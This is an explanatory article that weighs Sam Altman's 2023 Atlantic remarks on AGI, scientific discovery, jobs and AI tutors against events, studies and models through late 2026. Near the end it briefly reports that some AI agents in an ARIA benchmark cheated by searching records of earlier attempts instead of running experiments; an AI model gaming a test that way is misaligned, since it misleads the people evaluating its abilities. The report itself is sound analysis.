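# Sam Altman's 2023 expectations for AGI and superintelligence in The Atlantic, and what followed

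## The 2023 profile and the kinds of claim Altman made in it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2023 the magazine The Atlantic published a long profile of him, Ross Andersen's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* In it, Altman discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with broad human-level ability, and superintelligence, an intellect well beyond any human's, neither of which existed yet. He also talked about jobs, the chance that AI might kill people on an enormous scale, and how OpenAI would behave. The audio edition, *Does Sam Altman know what he is creating?*, is dated July 24, 2023, and the magazine ran the piece in its September 2023 print issue as *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*.

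Altman was 38 at the time. He had dropped out of Stanford, started several companies and run Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known programme for young start-ups. In 2015 he, Elon Musk and a number of AI researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. He became its chief executive in 2019. To raise money, OpenAI added a for-profit arm, which by 2023 employed more than 99 percent of its people. Microsoft invested $1 billion and then, reportedly, another $12 billion.

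ChatGPT was eight months old when the profile appeared. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within nine weeks of its release. Its strongest version ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading large language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam and write working code, but it also made things up. When Andersen asked it for sources on the history of the Japanese novel, it invented plausible titles by plausible authors. Altman told him it was more like a tool than a creature, since it could not pursue a goal by itself for long.

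Andersen first met Altman for the profile on a Monday morning in April, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. He later joined the East Asian leg of a world tour on which Altman met more than ten heads of state and government. In June, Andersen watched Altman speak in Seoul, at an event for which over 5,000 people had registered. Later that month, they talked for nearly an hour in a hotel lobby in Singapore, and Altman called Andersen that night on the way to his jet.

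The setting of Altman's remarks matters a little. He said "You are about to enter the greatest golden age" on stage, in answer to a question about what students should do about their careers, and it sounds like encouragement. He was blunter in private. The profile also includes older remarks, from sources such as a 2016 interview with The New Yorker and a 2022 question-and-answer session, which Andersen often marks only with "has said".

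### Two definitions of AGI

In a passage on what OpenAI's founders were seeking, Andersen explains AGI as something about as intellectually capable as "a typical college grad", and superintelligence as "an intellect decisively superior to that of any human". Both phrases are Andersen's, and Altman defines neither term in the profile. Altman does name a scientific breakthrough as the sign he would look for, the "big one" that would herald AGI.

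OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a much more demanding standard than equalling a college graduate, because the system has to do most of the work that people get paid for, better than they do and largely unsupervised. An AI that equalled a graduate in every exam would still fall short if nobody could leave it alone with a job for a month. OpenAI has also used looser wording. On a page called *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention work or autonomy.

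GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how much the choice of standard matters. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified. Astra had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI said the model could lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return. Very few college graduates can do all of that, so by the profile's standard AGI has arrived.

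Judged by the charter's standard instead, the launch did not establish that the same model was AGI. OpenAI has a test called GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, but the software newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that the company had left it out of the launch material. A high score would not have settled the matter anyway, as the newsletter concedes, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks and a job goes on for months.

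OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly even defined AGI in financial terms, as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Until the two companies rewrote their deal in April 2026, a finding that AGI had arrived would have ended certain payments to Microsoft. With that provision gone, Brockman could tell reporters that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as an admission that the word had become a marketing term.

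Some of the confusion comes from treating how general a system is and how intelligent it is as the same thing. Musser (2026) separates the two in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in Scientific American. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mostly about generality, told him that AGI came with language models, and had argued the same in print in 2023. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before the big companies took up the term, had been using Astra and found that it still lacked a creative spark. Altman told a Semafor conference in November 2026 that no clear line separates the time before AGI from the time after it. A clip of the remark then circulated as an announcement that OpenAI had built AGI, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in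 *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026).

### The missing date

Altman gave Andersen no year for AGI or superintelligence. The profile's dates for AGI, which a reader could easily mistake for his, come from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, where the median guess had moved from around 2050 to around 2026 in three and a half years. Altman's own remarks on timing are vaguer. He told his audience in Seoul to expect the future to happen "faster than the past". He had also said, before the interviews, that he expected the "marginal cost of intelligence" to fall very close to zero within ten years, but that is a prediction about the price of AI, not about when AGI would arrive.

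Altman came closer to giving a date in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an essay he wrote with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. It was published on May 22, between the San Francisco and Seoul meetings. The essay mostly argues for oversight, including an international agency, and describes superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three men wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would be better than experts in most fields and would produce as much as one of the biggest companies of 2023.

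The deadline is therefore May 2033, but the three called such a system only "conceivable" by then, which ordinarily means that the chance is high enough to be worth discussing. Someone who put the chance at 5 percent could have signed the sentence, and so could someone who put it at 80 percent. It contradicts almost only those who were sure in 2023 that it could not happen. The three will not have been wrong if no such system exists in June 2033, and if one appears years early, they will deserve some credit for taking the possibility seriously, though they did not predict it.

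It does, however, commit them to preparing early, since people who think such a thing is possible within ten years, and possibly catastrophic, can hardly wait. The essay draws this conclusion too, saying that given the risk to humanity's existence, "we can't just be reactive". Its wording is better suited to justifying precautions than to checking whether a prediction came true.

The sentence also contains two thresholds, and AI could cross one without the other. The first is expert skill, which tests can measure field by field once somebody has settled which fields count and who the experts are. The second is the output of a large corporation, which is a matter of quantity. Matching it would take a great many copies of a system working together on real tasks, with the computing power to run them and customers for what they produce. Sutskever seems to have had something similar in mind when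 he described future AI to Andersen as an "autonomous corporation", though he imagined one as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles, well beyond the essay's threshold.

Altman made a firmer prediction in 2025, when he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that people cannot do (Fortune, 2025). This implies that he thought their absence unlikely, so the statement can count against him in a way that the 2023 sentence cannot. The prediction is still loose, because plenty of software already does things that people cannot. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman were still writing about superintelligence as a future development when they proposed limits on how far it should exceed people on November 30, 2026.

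### Forecasts, conditions, hopes and commitments

It is also hard to say what would disprove much of what Altman said in the profile, so it helps to ask first what kind of claim he was making.

Some of Altman's claims are plain forecasts. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", he told Andersen, without attaching any condition. Employment figures can bear on this claim, but he gave neither a number nor a year. The disappearance of a single small occupation would therefore make it true, and strong employment data could never make it false, because the losses could always come later. His estimate of the chance of "existential calamity", which he put closer to 0.5 percent than to 50, is also hard to test, because the world's survival would be consistent with either number.

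Other forecasts depend on a condition. "Let's say that we do build this AGI", Altman began, supposing that some others would too. He went on to describe beautiful homes for everybody, and solar-powered robots that mine and refine their own minerals and build without human labour. Such a forecast fails only if AGI is built and the promised result does not follow. Someone who accepts the college-graduate yardstick can say that AGI already exists, but someone who prefers the charter's definition can disagree. Altman also did not say how long after AGI the homes should take to appear.

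Some of Altman's claims were hopes, which events can disappoint without showing that he was mistaken. He told Andersen that he hoped China would be willing to cooperate on AI in "a narrow way", enough to avoid destroying the world. It is fair to ask whether he had grounds for this hope and whether he did anything to bring it about.

Altman's hopes are sometimes hard to tell from his forecasts in the profile, partly because Andersen supplies many of the verbs. Altman "imagines" a near future in which an AI tutor gives every child a better education than the most privileged child gets today. He "longs for" the day when someone can tell an AI to work out the rest of physics. These would be very bold predictions, but they can't be proved wrong if they are only daydreams. It is reasonable to hold Altman to a claim when his own quoted words are "will" or "going to", but less so when Andersen writes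 only that he "imagines" it.

Other statements were commitments about what OpenAI would do. Altman said he would not take the company public. OpenAI had also pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on alignment, the work of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend. These statements are the easiest to check, because company filings and spending records exist or should exist. They should also be judged differently from forecasts. Nobody can control what AI will do to employment, but OpenAI's leaders largely control how the company spends its computing power, so missing the pledge would be a broken promise rather than a bad guess, and keeping it would not be evidence of anyone's foresight.

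Commitments also vary in strength. The pledge on computing power came from the company and specified an amount and a term, whereas the line about going public was Altman's stated intention in an interview. Commitments can also be conditional. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to estimate that chance and decide what counts as success before anyone could accuse the company of breaking this promise.

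### Who disagrees with whom

In the profile, Altman argued that AI would bring dangers and lost jobs but on the whole a far better life, and that it was wiser to release the technology early, so that people could get used to it, than to perfect it in secret. Sutskever shared the ambition but had turned mainly to alignment, which he considered the hardest technical problem ahead. He told Andersen that an AI might come to pursue purposes other than human flourishing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denied that large language models were a path to superintelligence. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, denied that GPT-4 had any grasp of what its words referred to and called it a "stochastic parrot". Andersen found Altman sincere but doubted that even generous redistribution would make up for the work and purpose people might lose. He thought that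 a technology this powerful called for "a vigorous new politics" and should not be steered by any one person or company.

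## Whether language models would lead to AGI and new science

Bender's charge that GPT-4 only parroted text did not trouble Altman much. He told Andersen that calling a model's output statistical correlation was not "the dunk that people think it is", because critics "have to admit that's all their own brain is doing". He thought simple operations produce new abilities once there are enough of them. Andersen pointed out that nobody understands the brain well enough to check the comparison, though he agreed that simple rules produce a great deal of complexity in nature.

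OpenAI had built its strategy on a similar surprise. In 2017 one of its researchers, Alec Radford, trained a small neural network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Inside it, he found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Sutskever wondered how much more a network might learn from more varied text, and told Radford to try the internet. A later model, GPT-2, could translate, though OpenAI had never trained it on sentences paired with their translations. Andersen wrote that by 2023 Altman and his researchers were praying to "the god of scale".

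Altman did not think scale alone would be enough, though. He imagined that the scientific breakthrough heralding AGI would come from a system that forms its own hypotheses and tests them in a simulation. He thought OpenAI would need to build something new "on top of" its language models before anyone could tell an AI to "figure out the rest of physics". He also found it "weird" to think of AGI as something in the cloud that used people as its hands. In March 2023 OpenAI had led a funding round for a company developing humanoid robots.

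Sutskever imagined superintelligence as more like a company than a scientist. It would be "an automated organization that does science and engineering and development and manufacturing", with many AIs working together at high speed. He drew partly on OpenAI's bots for the team video game Dota 2, which coordinated so well that they seemed to use "telepathy". His target differs from Altman's and may be easier to reach. Thousands of competent AIs could do a huge amount of research without any of them having an idea as good as Darwin's, much as most human laboratories work without one. Small versions run by people exist. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that in December 2026 Altman pointed to start-ups in which two or three founders direct a large fleet of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps.

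### Why language might not be enough

Bender objects that a language model learns which symbols tend to follow which, whereas people give words meaning by connecting them with things they have seen and handled. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a hypothetical octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their small talk. When one of them, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

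LeCun worries more about what text leaves out. Nobody writes down most of what a small child knows about how objects move and fall, so a system that learns only from text will miss it. He insisted that language models by themselves would never truly understand anything, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe".

Work by Ev Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, gives the critics some support. She found something like a next-word predictor in the brain's language network, which anticipates what comes next both when people speak and when they listen. But when people do harder reasoning, the brain uses several other systems as well. If machines divide the work the same way, a bigger language model would only improve one part, and there is no reason to expect the other parts to appear.

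Kenneth Li, a graduate student at Harvard, trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Inside the model, he found a geometric representation of the board and the current position. This result makes it hard to argue that a network trained only on symbols can learn nothing about what they stand for. But Othello is much simpler than the physical world, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 understood physics.

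Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a version of the objection that is specific to science. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models have mastered induction (drawing a rule from many cases) and are quickly mastering deduction (applying a rule to a case), but lack any mechanism for abduction (inventing a hypothesis that would explain observations). His example is general relativity. Einstein had too little data to induce the theory, and he could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concedes that a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly work out their consequences.

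An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues points the same way. They gave an AI model built for orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, the model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Zahavy goes further than this evidence allows when he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap. Einstein needed more than induction from data, but that doesn't show a network can't learn to make such leaps from the many texts that contain them.

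Neither of the two best-known critics had changed their mind by the end of 2025. LeCun left Meta that winter to start a company that builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. Bender published a book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, which treats the whole idea of artificial intelligence as hype. LeCun's and Altman's views are more similar than they seem, since both thought in 2023 that something more than language models would be needed. They disagreed about whether it would be added to the language model or largely replace it.

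### GPT-5, reasoning and mathematics

Altman told Andersen that OpenAI had not yet begun training GPT-5. The company released it on August 7, 2025. Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but many users were disappointed. Some missed the warmer manner of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn and then restored for paying customers within days. Others had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and sceptics concluded that scaling had reached its limit. The disappointment was weak evidence for that, because OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4 and people were comparing GPT-5 with those. GPT-6 Astra followed only thirteen months later.

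The training of language models had changed along with their size. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching text that people have written. In reasoning training, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. The model can therefore learn methods that nobody showed it. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its first model of this kind, o1, averaged 74 percent on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

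This is arguably the "something new", since it is a second stage of training on top of a language model. Altman seems to have thought by June 2025 that most of the hard ideas were in place. In an essay published that month, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, a successor to o1, "will take us very far", and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". LeCun can fairly answer that he only ruled out language models on their own, but a reasoning model still produces words one after another, which is the part of the design he most dislikes.

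The same essay forecast that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This came true in mathematics in May 2026, when an AI disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mullainathan, in whose orbit experiment a model had done badly, called the disproof a genuine conceptual advance. 张 reports him as saying that the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than simply using brute-force search. He added that it was still combining ideas from the existing mathematical literature, and that Einstein's breakthrough was of another kind.

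Other results followed, including an improved result on gaps between prime numbers, to which Astra contributed. Altman expects mathematical AI to find serious flaws in the encryption that protects data online. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, its main rival, announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet cryptography. The American authorities saw no immediate, widespread threat to the public, according to Sanders. Altman was right, at least about mathematics, when he said that "even the current models are obviously capable of net new discovery" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

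Mathematics may have come first partly because a mathematician can throw out bad guesses by checking the proofs, while a biologist may need months in a laboratory to test each one. A discovery is a true statement that is missing from the training data, so a model has to go beyond its data to make one, and in doing so it will also produce falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) puts this into mathematical form, starting from an earlier theory of why models make things up. Under that theory's assumptions, no learning algorithm could discover anything, because a model cannot tell the few unseen truths from the vast number of unseen falsehoods. The paper therefore adds a narrow frontier of conjectures, which the data make more plausible than noise without settling whether they are true. It then derives a limit on how much discovery a model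 can achieve there for a given amount of hallucination. If this is right, the tendency that led GPT-4 to invent books about the Japanese novel is related to the one Altman wanted more of.

### Outside mathematics

The historian Benjamin Breen gives a similar explanation in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026). He finds that the models do best where experts have already identified the problems, the data are digital, and someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Some historical research meets these conditions. Breen used the newest models of September 2026 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode 17th-century letters. He believes that groups of historians working with such models could make many real advances, which he says was not possible a year earlier. These are promising early results from one enthusiast, but they show that the models can help with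 research that doesn't involve equations.

Evidence from medicine will take longer. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a new trial had received rentosertib, a drug for a progressive lung disease that the company designed with generative AI. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients and run for 52 weeks. Even a success would only partly support Altman, because Andersen had already distinguished the general reasoner that Altman wanted from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Insilico's drug-design software is closer to AlphaFold. Altman expects big progress in biology and medicine next, but he acknowledged in December that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up a field with slow experiments and limited data.

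It is too early to judge Altman's hopes for robots. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" able to do real-world tasks. Because he wrote "may", a delay would not clearly prove him wrong. Some research groups have begun to combine the two parts of his 2023 vision by having an AI choose and plan experiments that robots then carry out.

### The Darwin experiment

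Andersen also gave Altman a thought experiment about creativity. He asked whether a model trained only on scientific and naturalistic works from before the 19th century, such as the Royal Society's archive and Aristotle's *History of Animals*, plus photographs of specimens, would arrive at Darwinism. Andersen chose evolution because discovering it takes no special instruments, just a more perceptive look at the facts. Altman said he wanted to "try exactly this" and believed the model would get there, though he thought it might require new ideas about how models become creative.

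The answer would be harder to mark than it sounds, because part of it was already in print by 1800. Charles Darwin's grandfather Erasmus suggested in the 1790s that all warm-blooded animals had a common origin. Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which later gave both Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace the idea of a struggle for existence, came out in 1798. A model whose answer was that species change over time might only be repeating Erasmus Darwin, so to pass it would have to find natural selection.

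Nobody seems to have published this exact experiment, but several people came close in 2026. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave them a similar goal that February when he proposed training a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove the knowledge, so researchers have to train a new model on old texts.

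The nearest thing to a Darwin test is the work of Michael Hla, an independent researcher who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900 to see whether it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla described to it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of the photon. But the model mostly failed, and 张 describes it as imitating the language of old physics without seeing how the phenomena were connected. Hla had even given it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, one of the main ideas behind general relativity, which supplied part of the leap that Zahavy thinks machines can't make.

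Radford, who found the neuron in the Amazon reviews, helped build a larger model of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that learned from English texts published before 1931. The researchers tested it on computer programming, which those texts could not have taught it. After seeing a few examples, talkie wrote some correct programs, all either one line long or small changes to an example. When shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues took this as a sign that it understood inverse functions, but said the ability still needed much improvement.

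They also found that talkie had information about events after its cutoff, including the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. A misdated book or a modern footnote in the training data is enough to cause such a leak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff may indicate one. Leaks matter a great deal here because a single modern preface to an old natural history book could expose the model to the idea of natural selection.

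Leaks would make a success doubtful, and failures would be nearly as hard to interpret because these models are small. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of old text, enough to match the original ChatGPT. But the original ChatGPT was weaker than GPT-4, and Altman was talking about a future system. The scans are also poor. In the team's tests, models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and about 70 percent as efficiently after some cleaning. Little of the surviving text is science. *TimeCapsule* (2026) presents a model trained on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, of which 2,125 were science or natural philosophy. That model can't serve as a Darwin test because its training period includes 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* came out.

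### Dates for AGI and the singularity

Altman has given dates more freely since 2023, but they are hard to reconcile. *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The singularity is a supposed point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In July 2026 he told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December 6 he had moved back to "on the eve of the singularity" on another podcast, where he also said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029. These phrases convey his excitement but are of little use as forecasts, because within eighteen months he described the same event as past, present and still to come.

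He was more definite in August 2026, when he told TIME, in an interview for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. The Japanese site Ledge.ai, in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), added that Astra already had the ability of an intern in AI research. The AGI forecast has a deadline, but Altman himself would decide whether it had been met, and outsiders may never see the system.

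The forecasters on Metaculus, whose median date for AGI was about 2026 when Andersen wrote, at least had a written standard. Andersen's figures appear to come from the site's question about the first "weakly general" AI, which opened in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass a conversational Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in under 100 hours of play. None of this requires making a scientific discovery or holding down a job. An AI that disproved Erdős's conjecture would still not qualify if it had never learned the game. So the 2026 median was not a forecast of what Altman meant by AGI. Metaculus also has a harder question, which includes assembling a model car, and in 2023 its forecasters expected an AI to meet that standard several years later.

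### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence for Altman's expectation would be a theory in physics or biology that a general-purpose AI thought of first, and that made a surprising prediction which experimenters then confirmed. Without such a theory, researchers can test AI on invented worlds. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built a benchmark in which AI agents try to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. Because no existing book contains those rules, the test works even on the strongest current models, which can't be tested on rediscovering Darwin's theory because they have already read about it. Agents can still cheat, and in early runs some searched the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

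Bender could keep her view whatever language models discover, because she denies that words mean anything to them. On her account, a model that produced a correct theory of quantum gravity would still be a parrot. LeCun's claim is easier to test, but only with a system that is recognisably a language model. The more simulators, cameras or robot arms engineers add, the more easily he can say that language alone was not enough. They could test this by removing the additions one at a time and seeing when the discoveries stop.

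## Jobs, education and the sharing of wealth

In 2023 Altman was already certain that AI would take over some office work. He complained to Andersen that many people in his field "pretend that it's only going to be good". He expected some jobs to disappear and far better ones to replace them, and he thought nobody would want to go back, but he couldn't say what the new jobs would be. He suspected that people would always prefer a human for some kinds of work, such as teaching. He also thought that knowing what to ask of a computer that can do anything would be very valuable.

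Altman's optimism came partly from history. He collects books about technological revolutions and recommended *Pandaemonium*, an anthology of letters and diaries by people who saw steam engines and power looms arrive. Some of them feared that human labour would soon be redundant, and they were wrong. Andersen accepted this but doubted that the past would remain a guide. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* he points out that the car put draft horses out of work permanently, and that earlier revolutions were manageable because they took a few generations.

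Motors replaced horses because they did the same work for less than it cost to keep a horse. People can do many more things than horses, and they can also retrain, own shares and vote. But a displaced worker can move to another kind of thinking only if AI isn't cheaper at that too, and Altman expects AI to be cheap at nearly all of it. The better jobs he expects would therefore have to come largely from work in which customers want a person. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he gave the example of chess, where the best players still care about beating each other although computers are far stronger. That is a fair example of people valuing human performance, but very few people make a living from chess.

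Andersen also worried about meaning. Most displaced factory workers in the American Rust Belt did find new jobs, he wrote, but many seem to find less meaning in filling warehouse orders than earlier generations found in building cars. Altman replied that family life, joking around and making things would survive. He told Cowen that he put "almost no probability mass" on a world where nobody has any meaning because AI does everything. That outcome is more extreme than the one Andersen feared, in which people would keep busy but feel they had lost status.

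### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a large language model could do their tasks, and compared employment between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their headline figure of 19 percent is the relative gap between these groups, since 89 is 19 percent less than 110. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

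Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap among young workers in exposed occupations came from hiring. Their separation rate, which covers resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be affecting them in particular, since much of what a new graduate knows is textbook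 knowledge that a model has also absorbed. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from comparing employment with Anthropic's data on whether people ask its Claude models to do a task outright or to help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

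French researchers found a similar fall in the hiring of newcomers. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined administrative hiring records with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. The number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least, as people stayed in their jobs and left fewer vacancies for others. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

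Canada doesn't fit this pattern. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare hiring in the six months before ChatGPT with the latest six months. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs AI could most easily take over. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs dropped from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring in the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, also mentioned American tariffs and swings in immigration. If young Canadians had trouble finding work of every kind, AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

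All three teams measured hiring separately from departures, and none found a wave of dismissals. But jobs can also disappear when firms don't replace people who resign. The hiring figures look the same whether a firm has cut a job permanently or is waiting for a better year to fill it, and it will take several more years to tell which has happened. France's Treasury directorate, DG Trésor, similarly thinks studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

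The evidence so far is compatible with Altman's claim that some jobs would disappear, but it does not support the idea of a sudden collapse in employment. It fits less well with the "golden age" he promised the students in Seoul. An American who was 20 when he spoke was about 23 in June 2026, and was therefore in the only age group in the ADP records that had clearly fallen behind.

### The most exposed occupations

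In 2023 Andersen listed the occupations most exposed to AI, drawing on a study led by Ed Felten, a Princeton professor. They included management analysts, lawyers, judges, teachers, professors, psychologists, financial advisers and loan officers. The French researchers' list, according to Le Monde Informatique, includes word-processing operators, translators, interpreters, journalists and analysts who prepare economic or commercial studies. Economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France rank accounting, administrative and secretarial staff as the most exposed (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*). Women hold nearly 63 percent of the 4.5 million most exposed French jobs, compared with about half of all jobs.

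Each list shows AI affecting desk work first. The lists differ largely because the researchers asked different questions. Felten's team matched AI's abilities with the human abilities that each occupation requires, such as written comprehension and deductive reasoning, so occupations that demand a lot of reasoning ranked highest. The French researchers had a language model rate the tasks in each occupation, and they allowed for expertise, physical presence and human contact. These allowances matter for judges, for example, because their work requires a lot of reasoning but few people would accept a verdict from a chatbot.

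Neither list forecasts who will lose their job. A highly exposed lawyer may earn more if AI lets her take on more cases. In the ADP records, age made more difference than Felten's list would suggest, since experienced people in exposed occupations kept pace with everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, while knowledge they gain through practice still protects them. If that is right, firms may be saving money on beginners now and leaving themselves with too few experienced people later.

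### Altman's later statements on work

Altman has not taken back his forecast. In June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he still expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and thought the world would grow rich fast enough to consider policies that had never been possible before. In a conversation with Cowen that October, he emphasized new kinds of work, citing Silicon Valley programmers, whose daily routine had changed almost completely within a year while they got more done. He also guessed that AI would largely run a whole division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years" and would one day do his own job better than he does.

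His tone had changed somewhat by June 2026. In the essay *Built for broad benefit*, he and his colleague Jakub Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They argued that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would have a lasting role in "deciding what is worth doing". Altman had told Andersen something similar three years earlier, when he talked about choosing what the computer should do. Customers who want to save on wages may not share this preference, and OpenAI itself hopes that AI systems will be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Altman has become more definite about which future he wants, but he still hasn't described the jobs that would employ most people in it.

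### AI tutors

Altman was most enthusiastic about education. He imagined an AI tutor that would learn about a student over many years and could explain any idea from any angle. Andersen found this hard to reconcile with Altman's choice of teaching as a job that would stay human. OpenAI had already helped the nonprofit Khan Academy build a tutor on GPT-4. It asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, partly because the model made so many mistakes.

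In a 2020 review of trials, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found that human tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 64th percentile. Altman hoped for more, since he imagined every child having something like an Oxford don as a tutor. But an AI tutor could be worth having even if it were much less effective than a human one, because it should cost far less per child.

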